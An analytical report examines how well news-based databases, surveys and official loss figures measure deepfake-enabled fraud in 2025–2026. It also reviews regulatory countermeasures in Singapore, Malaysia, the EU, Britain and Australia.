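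Booth also reported that incidents of malicious actors using AI had risen eightfold since 2022. That figure includes disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons as well as scams, so it doesn't measure the rise in deepfake fraud alone. The starting number was also small. If 57% of the 346 incidents in 2025 involved malicious actors, there were about 197 that year and about 25, an eighth as many, in 2022.

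The rise is still too large to attribute to growing interest in AI generally. Booth reported that the total number of incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, or 2.25-fold overall, and that the 2025 total had already passed the previous year's by October. Recorded incidents of malicious use therefore grew much faster than the database as a whole. If journalists had become more interested in all AI incidents, the other kinds should have grown at a similar rate. But journalists may have become especially interested in deepfakes, and these figures cannot distinguish that from a real increase in the use of deepfakes.

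### The June 2026 test of the tracker

When Booth's article appeared in January 2026, nobody had fully validated the tracker. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared the tracker's method with human judgment. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents from the raw reports, then settled their disagreements. The researchers compared the agreed answers with those of eight language models given the same instructions. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

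The reviewers often disagreed about severity. The researchers measured this with quadratic weighted kappa, which suits ratings that have a natural order:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ is proportional to (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one reviewer chose rating i while the other chose j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often that would happen by chance. Squaring the difference between the two ratings makes a three-point gap count nine times as much as a one-point gap. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

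The reviewers' agreement score for severity was 0.31, which is "fair" on the usual scale. This means that their disagreement, weighted by size, was 69% of what chance would have produced, not that they agreed on 31% of the ratings. Anyone using the tracker to judge how serious AI harms are should be cautious, but the severity rating does not affect whether an incident counts as fraud.

On severity, domain and cause, several models agreed with the settled answers at least as well as the two reviewers had agreed with each other. This comparison favors the models, because discussion probably removed some of each reviewer's mistakes. A competent rater should therefore find it easier to match the settled answers than to match one reviewer working alone. Where the reviewers' own agreement score was only 0.31, it was also not hard to beat.

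The models did worst on the AI Act's risk levels, where four of the eight scored below chance. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 to suggest clearer instructions. With these, Opus matched or beat the reviewers' level of agreement on all five classifications. But the researchers developed and tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may be smaller on other incidents. They plan to set aside a separate set of human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

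The subdomain matters most for fraud. Models that scored below the human level on subdomains fell short by about one of the ten incidents, which the researchers reasonably treated as noise. The choice of incidents is a larger problem. The researchers took one from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common, so only two of the ten involved malicious actors. Two cases are too few to establish how often the tracker misclassifies fraud or classifies something else as fraud.

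The models also differed in consistency when they classified an incident three times. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time. The researchers intend to run a larger study and reclassify the whole database with a better model, so the figures for past years may change. Mylius's claim and Booth's figure of an eightfold rise both predate the pilot.

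### Fraud's share of each batch

Atherton's roundups allow a simpler count, without a language model. The 18 fakes he cited in February made up 17% of the 108 new IDs, but he chose them as examples and did not try to list every case of fraud.

A wider rule would count every ID whose title describes someone using AI to fake a person, real or invented, as part of a fraud. Applied to all 108 titles, it adds eight:

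- the "Phantom Hacker" scheme, which reportedly used AI to manipulate voices and identities (1280)
- the fake Jason Momoa romance (1285)
- a South Korean ring that allegedly used deepfake identities to traffic people into scam operations in Cambodia (1291)
- an investment video that reportedly cost a Turkish couple 1.5 million lira, or about $35,000 (1319)
- a romance scam that allegedly took one bitcoin from a recently divorced investor (1327)
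- the fake endorsements in Montenegro and Bosnia (1338)
- the cloned voice in Indore (1339)
- fake pastors who asked for donations (1355)

The total is then 26, or 24% of the batch. This excludes two borderline cases. One is a phishing campaign (1275) that impersonated Australian government services rather than a person. The other is a fake Facebook identity aimed at the daughter of a Scottish man in a coma (1287), excluded because the title does not mention money. Including both would raise the share to 26%.

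For the next two batches, Atherton sorted all the IDs into groups himself.

| Batch | New IDs | Fraud IDs | Share | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 18 | 17% | The fakes Atherton cited |
| The same batch, wider rule | 108 | 26 | 24% | Every title that describes a faked person in a fraud |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 22 | 20% | Atherton's group for synthetic-media scams and consumer fraud |
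| May to July 2026 | 148 | 27 | 18% | Atherton's group for AI-enabled scams, impersonation and fraud infrastructure |

The shares look steady if the 18 cited cases represent the first batch, but they seem to fall under the wider rule. Applying that rule to the last batch would make the drop steeper, because at least five of the 27 cases counted there involve no faked person: the two missing dogs, the 15,500 domains that used Keitaro, and the KT and 007TG programs. Removing them leaves at most 22 cases, or 15% of the batch.

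None of these differences is large for batches of this size. Even if each batch were a random sample of AI incidents, a share near 20% would have a margin of error of about six to eight percentage points.

The batches are not random samples, and fraud's share of each depended partly on where Atherton searched. Nine of the 22 fraud cases in his May roundup came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, where he had been looking for missed incidents. Without those nine, fraud would have made up 13 of the remaining 100 IDs. In the next batch, the search in Kosovo lowered fraud's share because he mostly found political fakes there. At least 15 of that batch's 148 IDs concern Kosovo, and only one of those, a fake cure for joint pain (1518), is in the fraud group. Without the 15, fraud would have made up 26 of 133 IDs, or 20%.

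Fraud's share fell from 20% to 18% between the two batches with the regional cases included, but rose from 13% to 20% without them. The direction of the apparent trend therefore depends on which country's news an editor decided to read. Excluding the regional cases is an imperfect adjustment, since the Balkan searches also found some political incidents that remain in the 100.

The database was growing faster in late summer 2026 than a year earlier. Its IDs had reached at least 1697 by 19 September, according to *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*. The editors had therefore added at least 79 since the end of July, or about 48 a month. From August to October 2025, Atherton had logged 101, or about 34 a month.

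The newer additions also include clusters of cases unrelated to fraud. In September 2026 the editors added at least two cases of American police officers who had used licence-plate readers to track wives or girlfriends. A local television station had reported one of these, the case in Kechi, Kansas, in October 2022. Each such case reduces fraud's share of its batch, even if fraud is as common as before.

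### Why a steady share says little about growth

Fraud's share of new IDs can stay the same or fall while the number of fraud cases rises. Between the May and August roundups, fraud fell from 20% to 18% of new IDs, but the number of fraud IDs rose from 22 to 27 because the whole batch was larger. Fraud's share can also rise because another kind of incident became less common.

The number of IDs is not a direct measure of fraud either. It depends on three things:

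recorded cases = frauds committed × proportion that reporters cover × proportion of those that editors add

Suppose criminals commit 1,000 deepfake frauds in three months (all figures here are invented). Reporters cover 4% of them, and the editors add half of the covered cases to the database, creating 20 IDs. If the number of frauds doubles but reporters cover only 2%, the editors still add 20 IDs. If the number of frauds stays at 1,000 but reporters cover 8%, the editors add 40.

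Both changes in coverage are plausible. Coverage of each case may fall as the fraud becomes common. One phone call to a British energy firm made international news in 2019, partly because it was so unusual, but editors have less reason to report another deepfake of Musk in 2026. However, Atherton told Booth that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

The last term in the equation depends on how much time the editors have. Atherton adds far more incidents than anyone else, so he adds fewer scam incidents in months when he works on robotaxis or court filings.

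### Which frauds get into the database

The database is more likely to record a fraud if journalists have a reason to write about it, such as a famous face, a large loss or a victim willing to speak. The February batch includes a $300 cream order because the buyer and her surgeon went to a national television programme. Most people who lose $300 don't do that, so small losses are probably much more common than the database suggests. Companies that pay a fake executive also have reasons to keep quiet.

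The journalist must also mention AI. A report that calls a video a deepfake can lead to an incident ID even if nobody has examined the video. The database misses a real deepfake if the victim and the reporter both take it for an ordinary scam. The first error raises the count and the second lowers it, but their sizes are unknown. The tracker can't correct them because its model uses the same reports.

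A rising count of incidents can also partly reflect a rising amount of AI news. The OECD runs a separate monitor that draws its incidents from a large collection of news articles. By mid-September 2026, it listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. According to the OECD, incidents seemed to be getting more media attention but had fallen as a share of all AI news.

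Language is another source of bias. Gaps like the one Atherton found in the Balkans probably remain for other regions where few people submit reports and no editor has done a similar search, so a country with no entries may have as much deepfake fraud as one with ten.

Late additions can create a false impression of recent growth. A chart by ID creation date would show a burst of Croatian health scams in spring 2026, although one of them dates from 2023 and three from 2024. A chart by incident date avoids this mistake, but its latest months always look too low because the editors have not yet found many of the cases that belong there.

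Atherton warned readers about these problems in August 2026. He described his categories as "editorial groupings rather than as measures of how frequently particular harms occurred", and wrote that concentrations in a country or company partly reflected what he had researched. He gave no such warning in February, but the same caution applies to that batch.

Atherton defends the method by arguing that news remains one of the best public sources on AI's harms. He told Booth that journalists cover only some incidents, that people submit only some of those to the database, and that all the reporting in the world is "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI. News reports are hard to replace as a source on how a scam works, who appeared in it and roughly when it happened. Mylius is working with the database and the AI Governance Taskforce, a group at Arcadia Impact, on ways to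 interpret such incomplete data. They are borrowing methods from disease surveillance, where officials also have to estimate an illness's spread from the cases they know about.

Compulsory reporting is unlikely to fill the gap soon. The EU's AI Act and a California law on advanced AI require developers to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious or safety-critical ones. A scam that used a deepfake of a minister to take a pensioner's savings would probably not qualify, and the developer of the software may never learn of it.

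## What the loss figures published in 2026 measure

Victims tell banks and police about many frauds that no journalist covers, so loss figures could help check the database without relying on news reports. But most totals people quote about deepfakes cover fraud of every kind, and at least one draws on the database itself.

### The £9.4 billion in The Guardian

The Guardian's article on the roundup reported an estimate that UK consumers had lost £9.4 billion to fraud in nine months. The figure appears to come from *£9.4 billion stolen from UK consumers in a year* (2025), a press release from the British fraud-prevention service Cifas. It describes a survey of 2,000 adults that the polling company Opinium carried out for the Global Anti-Scam Alliance between 26 February and 10 March 2025. The losses covered 12 months, not nine, and nearly all of them occurred before the events in Atherton's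 batch.

One in five respondents said scammers had taken money from them, and the average loss was £878.60. The UK has about 54 million adults, so

0.20 × 54,000,000 × £878.60 ≈ £9.5 billion,

which is close to the published total. The estimate therefore rests on what about 400 people remembered losing. Shopping scams were the most common type, affecting 45% of victims, and the press release gives no separate figure for deepfakes.

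Cifas' *Scammers stole £11.4 billion from UK people in last 12 months* (2024) reported a higher total from the previous year's survey. The fall is not good evidence that fraud declined, because the pollsters had since started excluding the largest 2% to 5% of reported losses.

*The ripples of scams*, a study by Strange, Leader and Niblett for Which?, estimated that UK adults lost about £960 million in a year, roughly a tenth of the other survey's estimate. That looks too low, since victims reported losing £879.8 million to investment fraud alone in 2025, according to City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026). The true total for all scams probably lies between the two estimates, but neither survey shows how much of it involved a faked face or voice.

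### The FBI's $893 million

The most useful official figure comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI's service for reporting online crime. In April 2026 it published losses from AI-related complaints for the first time, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) noted. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 such complaints and losses of $893,346,472. The share of all reported losses is

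$893 million ÷ $20,877 million = 4.3%.

AI-related complaints made up 2.2% of the roughly one million that the center received.

Each complaint has at most one crime type, such as investment fraud or extortion. "AI Related" is a separate label for complaints whose information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add such labels, but the FBI does not describe any test of whether the criminals used AI. The label could therefore cover a loss to a website called Quantum AI even if the fraudsters used no AI, while leaving out a ransom paid after a call with a cloned voice if the victim never suspected the cloning.

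The label also covers much more than deepfakes. The FBI's examples include chatbots that write romantic messages or imitate a chief executive's emails.

| Type of crime | AI-related losses in 2025 | Share of all losses from that crime |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support scams | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
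| Romance and confidence scams | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment scams | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

The FBI uses the term "business email compromise" for scams that trick companies and their suppliers into sending payments, including scams that impersonate executives by phone or video. The romance category includes calls about a relative in trouble. Victims reported just over $5 million in AI-related losses from these calls.

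The table supports part of Atherton's finding. He saw investment fraud most often among the fakes in news reports, and it also accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses that victims reported to the FBI. Victims can report losses to the FBI whether or not journalists cover their cases, so the FBI data is a largely independent check.

The case for calling deepfakes the "default" is weaker. Even in investment fraud, complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only 7.3% of losses. If AI played a part in half of the $8.6 billion investors lost, the FBI's label must have missed about 85% of AI-related losses. That is possible, but the data don't establish it.

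The FBI suggests the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion shows that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The gap alone can't show this, because it would be just as large if most of the fraudsters had used no AI.

The FBI's breakdown is also incomplete. The crime types in its AI table add up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which leaves about 8,900 complaints and $95 million without a type. Because the label was new, there is no earlier figure to measure growth from.

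### British and Australian figures

Victims in England, Wales and Northern Ireland identified AI as a factor in 193 reports in 2024–25 and 956 in 2025–26, according to the City of London Police, which lead the response to fraud in Britain. Their reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Investment fraud was again the largest category, and victims commonly described AI-generated videos of trusted public figures.

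The police recorded an eightfold rise in a year, but they can only count victims who recognised AI and mentioned it. Public awareness of deepfakes grew over the same period. A new reporting service, Report Fraud, also replaced Action Fraud in December 2025, and different questions could have prompted more people to mention AI. The increase is consistent with rapid growth in deepfake fraud, but it isn't a reliable measure of how large that growth was.

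The amounts are also small. The £9.6 million is about 1% of what victims reported losing to investment fraud in 2025. The American share is higher, perhaps because the FBI applies its label even when AI is mentioned only in passing.

Some summaries attribute much more British fraud to AI. The OECD's *AI-Enabled Scams Cause Surge in UK Financial Fraud Losses* (2026), a machine-written entry, links AI-enabled scams to losses of more than £576 million in 2025. That is the total for all authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick someone into sending a bank transfer, and it includes payments for concert tickets that never arrived. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association, puts the total at £576.4 million and does not specify how much involved AI.

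Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre put losses from all scams in 2025 at more than A$2 billion. Another Australian figure, 19,400 scam removals in 2025/26, is an even less direct measure of money lost to deepfakes. It was up 182%, which implies about 6,900 removals the year before. The number of removals depends on how many scams exist, but also on how many staff search for them, how much of the search they automate and how quickly web hosts respond. If a regulator doubles its effort, removals can double while fraud stays the same. Fraudsters who replace each removed site with a new one also raise the count without necessarily finding another victim.

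### How Surfshark's total for 2025 more than doubled

Surfshark, which sells privacy and security software, publishes the best-known estimate of worldwide losses to deepfake fraud. News organisations such as Euronews (2026) reported its estimate of $1.1 billion for 2025, which the company has since more than doubled.

| When published | Losses in 2025 | Losses in 2024 | Earlier losses |
|---|---|---|---|
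| October 2025 | About $1 billion so far | Nearly $400 million | $130 million, 2019 to 2023 |
| January 2026 | $1.1 billion | $360 million | $128 million, 2020 to 2023 |
| May 2026 | $1.65 billion | – | – |
| November 2026 | $2.52 billion | $335 million | $83 million, 2020 to 2023 |

The four rows come from IT-Online, Surfshark's *Facebook led in deepfake-related fraud in 2025* (2026), KnowBe4's *Deepfake Fraud Causes Billions in Losses* (2026) and Surfshark's *Deepfakes cost billions as incidents hit 114 countries* (2026).

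Surfshark collects deepfake incidents reported in the news and adds up the losses. An earlier version of the study combined the AI Incident Database with a list kept by Resemble AI, according to DRJ. By November, Surfshark was also using the OECD's monitor, so some of the increase for 2025 probably came from the extra source and some from news that arrived late. Surfshark lowered its figures for earlier years at the same time, so it must also have removed or revalued some cases.

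None of this is an independent check on the February finding. One of the three sources is the database Atherton edits, and the other two also rely on news reports. Voronoi reports that Resemble AI drew 1,567 incidents from 3,253 news stories for its 2025 report. Surfshark counted only 970 incidents in 2025, even with two more sources, which suggests that the total depends heavily on what researchers count as an incident.

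Resemble AI sells voice cloning and deepfake detection. The company and Surfshark both benefit commercially when the public worries about deepfakes, though that doesn't make their data wrong.

A few very large cases can dominate such a total. Surfshark found $3.91 billion in losses from 768 fraud incidents since 2020, an average of about $5.1 million each. Half of the 2025 losses fell in the last three months of the year. Surfshark does not name the cases responsible, but in October and November 2025 European police acted against a cryptocurrency fraud network that had laundered more than €700 million (about $810 million). If Surfshark included the whole amount, this network would account for almost two-thirds of that quarter's losses. It could also help explain why 14 European countries each have losses above $50 million, since Surfshark divides the loss from an international case equally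 among the countries involved. Some of the laundered money may have come from people who never saw a deepfake.

Losses appear to rise or fall depending on whether the same exceptional quarter is counted. Surfshark reported a 55% increase in the 12 months to September 2026, a period that includes it. In the first nine months of 2026 alone, losses were $972 million, 23% less than the total of about $1.26 billion for the same months of 2025. The fall is no more reliable than the rise, because Surfshark may later find more cases from 2026, as it did for 2025.

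The total can also include mistakes from news reports or database entries, such as the AI Incident Database's attribution of the whole Swedish share-tip loss to deepfake advertisements. But the method misses victims whose stories never reached a journalist. Surfshark's total for the United States since 2020 is $705 million, less than the FBI's figure for AI-related losses in 2025 alone.

### What Deloitte's $40 billion covers

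The $40 billion projection dates from 2024, when Deloitte's Center for Financial Services predicted that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach that amount by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Deloitte scored each of the 26 types of fraud in the FBI's statistics by how much generative AI might increase it. It then assumed a growth rate for each type under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios, guided by past trends and its own fraud specialists' opinions.

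Deloitte's projection starts from a figure for fraud in general, close to the $12.5 billion that Americans reported losing to all internet crime in 2023. Most of those losses involved methods that needed no deepfake. Deloitte did not count deepfakes or use the AI Incident Database, so its projection is independent of Atherton's finding but is not a test of it.

Sellers of security products have nevertheless treated the projection as a measure of deepfakes. *Deepfake Scams Are Reshaping Financial Crime*, a white paper from the deepfake-detection company DuckDuckGoose, says "deepfake-enabled financial crime" is growing by 32% a year from $12.3 billion. That supposed starting point, for one country in one year, is about 150 times Surfshark's latest estimate of worldwide deepfake losses from 2020 to 2023, which is $83 million.

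Deloitte's forecast has been close to total recorded losses so far. Growth of 32% a year from $12.3 billion in 2023 would give $16.2 billion in 2024 and $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI recorded $16.6 billion and $20.9 billion. But this does not confirm that generative AI caused the growth. Annual losses rose by about $8.4 billion between 2023 and 2025, and AI-related complaints account for $0.9 billion of the 2025 total. Even if all of that were new since 2023, it would explain about 11% of the increase. The other 89% could include fraud in which victims didn't notice the use of AI, or it could all be unrelated to AI.

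Deloitte advises banks and, in its article, urges them to invest in training and fraud-detection software. The projection is best read as a forecast of fraud in the United States that includes an assumption about what causes it.

### How much the official figures miss

Most victims never report a scam. Gallup's *United States of Scams* estimated that 15 million Americans were victims in 2025, about 15 times the number of complaints to the FBI. In the 2024 British survey that Cifas publicised, 71% of victims had not gone to the police.

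The Consumer Federation of America tried to account for unreported losses. It estimated that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025, about 7.1 times what they reported, and put AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Multiplying the FBI's $893 million by 7.1 gives $6.3 billion, so the organisation evidently used one multiplier for every kind of crime. This is only right if victims report AI-related losses as often as other losses. Someone who loses $145,000, the average in the FBI's AI-related investment complaints, is probably more likely to report it than someone who loses $50. If so, $6.3 billion is too high for the fraud that victims would recognise as involving AI.

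No multiplier can correct for victims who report the fraud but do not know that AI played a part. After months of calls, an investor may remember the friendly adviser better than the advertisement. UK Finance notes that investment victims take longer than others to discover the fraud, so some of the losses banks recorded in 2025 probably came from frauds that began earlier.

Other errors push the figures up. Victims may blame AI for a human mimic or a badly dubbed clip, and they need only mention AI for the FBI to apply its label. For business email compromise, though, the figure looks too low. In the New York indictment, prosecutors itemised losses totalling $20.3 million at five American organisations, equal to two-thirds of the FBI's AI-related total for that crime in 2025. The alleged scheme ran for about 20 months, so some of those losses may belong to other years, but it would still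 be surprising if one gang had taken so much of the national total.

### Whether deepfakes add to fraud or replace older methods

Neither the FBI nor the City of London Police can tell how much of the money lost to AI-related fraud would have been lost without AI, because they do not know what the victims would have done. When a gang replaces a celebrity's stolen photograph with a fake video, the video adds nothing to total losses if the victims would have paid just as much without it, although police may now record those losses as AI-related. If the video persuades more people to pay, or persuades each of them to pay more, some of the losses are new. The British police describe criminals as using AI to support existing types of fraud, which is consistent with both cases.

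The British banks' figures come closest to showing whether the losses are new or have shifted from other kinds of fraud. Combined losses from investment, purchase, romance and advance-fee scams (which ask for a payment to release a larger sum) rose by about £113 million in 2025, while losses from other payment fraud fell by about £58 million. Even if that entire fall came from criminals switching to the four growing scams, about £55 million of the increase would be new. The figures do not connect the new losses to deepfakes.

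Investment scams contributed most, with losses up 40% to £221.5 million. UK Finance attributes the growth to fraudulent advertisements and social media posts, where fake endorsements are common. But British investment-scam losses had already reached £171.7 million in 2021, before convincing fakes were cheap to make. They fell to £107.8 million in 2023, while voice cloning was becoming easier, and then doubled by 2025. The 2025 total was 29% above the 2021 peak before allowing for inflation. The average loss per case rose only slightly, from about £14,200 in 2021 to £14,900 in 2025, so the increase came mainly from more victims.

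By contrast, losses from what UK Finance calls CEO fraud, in which a criminal poses as an executive, were the lowest it has recorded. It credited the banks' prevention work and better-informed customers. If cheap voice cloning had greatly increased this crime in Britain, losses should have risen unless prevention improved even faster. UK Finance (2026) also reports a 12% fall in impersonation of banks, the police and other organisations, but this is weaker evidence about voice cloning because customers rarely know how a particular bank employee sounds.

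In complaints to the FBI, investment fraud victims who mentioned AI lost an average of about $145,000, against $117,000 for those who did not. In business email compromise the averages were $224,000 and $122,000, though only 135 complaints mentioned AI. Victims who mentioned AI lost less on average in romance scams ($30,000 against $40,000) and technical support scams ($34,000 against $45,000). If AI reliably increased the loss per victim, those who mentioned it should have lost more in all four categories. The higher averages for investors and companies may also arise because people who lose a great deal have more reason to find out how the fraudsters deceived them, and so to mention AI.

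## Measures against impersonation fraud and their results, 2025 to 2026

A fraudster who impersonates a well-known person has to make the fake, distribute it and collect victims' money. Governments have written rules for all three stages, but many took effect in 2026 or will take effect later, so few results exist yet. Most of the evidence comes from Singapore, which acted early and publishes detailed figures.

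| Measure | What it requires | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK reimbursement rule | Banks repay most victims of fraudulent transfers | In force since October 2024 |
| Singapore's restriction orders | Banks restrict a likely victim's payments when police order it | In force since July 2025 |
| Singapore's orders to Meta | Facebook looks for fakes of officials and other people at risk | In force since September 2025 |
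| Malaysia's advertiser checks | Large social networks verify who is advertising | In force since June 2026 |
| EU AI Act, transparency duties | AI companies mark what their systems produce, and users disclose deepfakes | In force since August 2026 |
| Singapore's social media code | Platforms verify advertisers and review every advertisement | Platforms have until 31 January 2027 |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Banks, telecoms companies and platforms prevent and respond to scams | Most duties start on 31 March 2027 |
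| EU payment services regulation | Banks refund some victims, and platforms sometimes repay the banks | Does not apply yet |

### Labels and consent checks

Voice-cloning companies could refuse to clone a voice without the speaker's consent. Consumer Reports found few effective checks of this kind, and a fraudster blocked by one company can switch to another or to free software.

Content Credentials are signed records of a file's origin. A camera or editing program calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents. It signs the hash, along with details of how it made the file, using a private cryptographic key. Software with the matching public key can then tell whether anyone has altered the file since. AI companies can also use these records to declare that a video is synthetic. But a fraudster can make a copy without the record by filming the screen, and a missing record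 proves little because many genuine videos don't have one either.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required AI companies to add machine-readable marks to what their systems generate, and anyone who deploys a deepfake to disclose it, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Systems on the market before August had until 2 December to add the marks. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a July amendment postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but left these duties in place. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me*.

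When a scam uses a deepfake, disclosure rules require the fraudster to label it. Someone stealing money in a finance minister's name will not add the label, and the fine for omitting it is minor compared with a prison sentence for fraud.

The marking duty is more promising because it falls on the AI company. But fraudsters choose the tool, and can pick one that adds no mark or an old version already on their computer. Marks will therefore mostly catch careless fraudsters. For example, Google's watermark exposed one of the fake weight-loss videos that used a London hospital's name, but only after the video was online.

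A platform could check advertisements for such marks before accepting them. Honest advertisers use AI too, so a mark would only be a reason to look more closely. The duties are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on fraud.

### Checking advertisers and matching faces

In June 2024, Singapore began by requiring platforms such as Facebook and the marketplace Carousell to verify only the sellers they considered risky, and it let Facebook verify only selected advertisers. Facebook failed to curb scam advertisements in the second half of that year, according to The Star's *Facebook advertisers must verify their identities by end-June* (2025). Fraudsters could avoid the check by posting for free. Singapore's home affairs ministry noted that Meta checked only paid advertisements, while the police figures also included unpaid posts.

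On 24 September 2025 Singapore's police gave Meta six days to introduce measures against Facebook advertisements, accounts and pages that impersonated senior officials. The Ministry of Home Affairs said in *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025) that fraudsters had increasingly used videos and pictures of these officials over the previous year. Meta replied that it already had specialised systems for finding impostors, including facial recognition, and had improved its detection, according to TechNadu's *Singapore Orders Meta to Implement Facebook Anti-Scam Measures*.

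Face matching software compares the people in a suspicious advertisement with reference pictures of public figures, so it can only recognise people whose pictures it has. Real advertisements show celebrities too, so the platform needs other signs of a scam besides a match.

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs reported in *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026) that scams impersonating the listed officials became less common after the first order, but that fraudsters switched to people who were not on the list. The ministry gave no figures for either change. A second order, in January 2026, added other officials and anyone the police thought at high risk, including people whose impersonation had already been reported. Meta also had until 30 June to protect notable Facebook users in Singapore.

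A longer list makes switching harder, but someone like Amron, well known only to his patients, might not join it until fakes of him had appeared. The invented doctors in the London hospital videos would not match anyone.

#### Whether scams fell in Singapore

Scam cases on the online services that Singapore regulates most closely fell by 36.5% in 2025, from 31,184 to 19,787, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Over 9 in 10 pieces of criminal cybercontent taken down were scams*. Scams of all kinds fell from 51,501 to 37,308. By subtraction, all other cases fell by 14%, from 20,317 to 17,521. The larger fall on the closely regulated services is what one would expect if the rules worked.

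That advantage disappeared in the first half of 2026. Cases on the regulated services fell by 14.1% from the same period of 2025, and all scam cases fell by 14.4%, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026).

Facebook did better than the other services, with cases falling by 35.9%, to about 2,040, and the timing fits the two orders to Meta. But scams that began with a phone call fell even faster, by 49.1%, and the orders had nothing to do with those. The orders probably helped, but nobody can tell how much, because the police credit several measures for the improvement and count scams of every kind together, with no separate figure for deepfakes or fake endorsements.

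There is little sign that the fraudsters moved to other services in Singapore. Cases on Carousell rose by 227 from a year earlier, while those on Facebook fell by about 1,140, and Carousell scams typically involve goods that never arrive. Social media impersonation cases rose by 47.9% to 587, but in two-thirds of them the fraudster wrote to the contacts of a hijacked WhatsApp account, which needs no fake video. The fraudsters could have moved their advertisements to other countries, which Singapore's figures would not include.

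Investment scam cases fell by 16.2% but losses fell by only 5.1%, to S$169.8 million (about US$132 million), so the average loss rose from about S$66,500 to S$75,300.

#### Wider rules for advertisements

Since 1 June 2026, Malaysia has required social networks with more than eight million users in the country to verify everyone who pays for an advertisement, according to The Star's *Verification needed for sponsored ads on social media* (2026). The deputy communications minister said many sponsored posts had used well-known people's pictures to promote dubious investments and gambling.

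Singapore announced a similar rule in August. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok have until 31 January 2027 to verify advertisers against government records (Chee, 2026, *Social media platforms must verify advertisers' identities under new Singapore code*). The Singapore Police Force's *Code of Practice for Social Media Services* (2026) also requires them to review every advertisement before people in Singapore can see it. They must investigate advertisements that use cloaking and keep checking links after approval, because a fraudster can redirect an approved link.

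The code also bans advertisements for financial services unless the advertiser has a licence or a licensed firm's permission. This could work better against fake endorsements than any deepfake detector, because the reviewer doesn't have to decide whether the video of the minister is real. However, the rule doesn't cover advertisements for creams and diet patches. Experts also told Chee (2026) that scammers could still pose as representatives of legitimate companies that advertise.

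Singapore is also raising its fines for platforms that ignore an order. The maximum has been S$1 million (about US$775,000), plus S$100,000 for each day the platform continues after conviction. On 9 September, parliament passed a law that raises the maximum to S$10 million (Sun, 2026, *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws*). The minister will decide when it takes effect (Parliament of Singapore, 2026, *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*).

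Goh (2026), in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, told parliament that this would be the highest fixed financial penalty in Singapore's laws. He justified it partly by citing the S$4.9 million one victim had lost to scammers posing as senior officials. The penalty is still small for Meta, which by its own rough estimate earned $7 billion a year worldwide from higher-risk scam advertisements, or about S$10 million every ten hours. However, the authority can impose the penalty for each breach, so repeated failures could become expensive.

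The same law lets a computer program order the removal of scam content that it identifies with high confidence. Goh promised human review of less certain cases, regular audits and a right of appeal. Automatic orders could shorten the time a fake stays online, which matters if a few hours are enough to collect victims' phone numbers. But deepfake detectors do poorly on material from the internet, so a program that relied on them alone would probably order the removal of some genuine videos and miss many fakes.

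#### Australia, Europe and Britain

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework requires banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms to take action to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams, but most of the duties begin only on 31 March 2027, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, a page from the financial regulator ASIC. Penalties can reach A$50 million (about US$33 million) for each breach, and victims will be able to sue for damages, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026).

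The EU agreed on a new payment services regulation in November 2025. Large platforms and search engines will be allowed to carry financial services advertisements only from firms authorised in the country concerned, as Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation* reported. A platform will also have to compensate a bank that has refunded a victim, but only if the platform had been told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it, according to Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough*.

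That condition addresses the obvious objection that platforms should not have to pay for a fraud they knew nothing about. But it could also let them avoid paying for a fraud that continues openly. New copies of the lipedema advertisement, for example, kept replacing those that Amron's staff reported. A platform that promptly removed every reported copy might owe nothing, even if more people were defrauded through each new one.

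The member states approved the regulation by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). Its measures will apply 18 to 21 months after publication in the EU's official journal, according to *Ue*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, so they cannot start before spring 2028.

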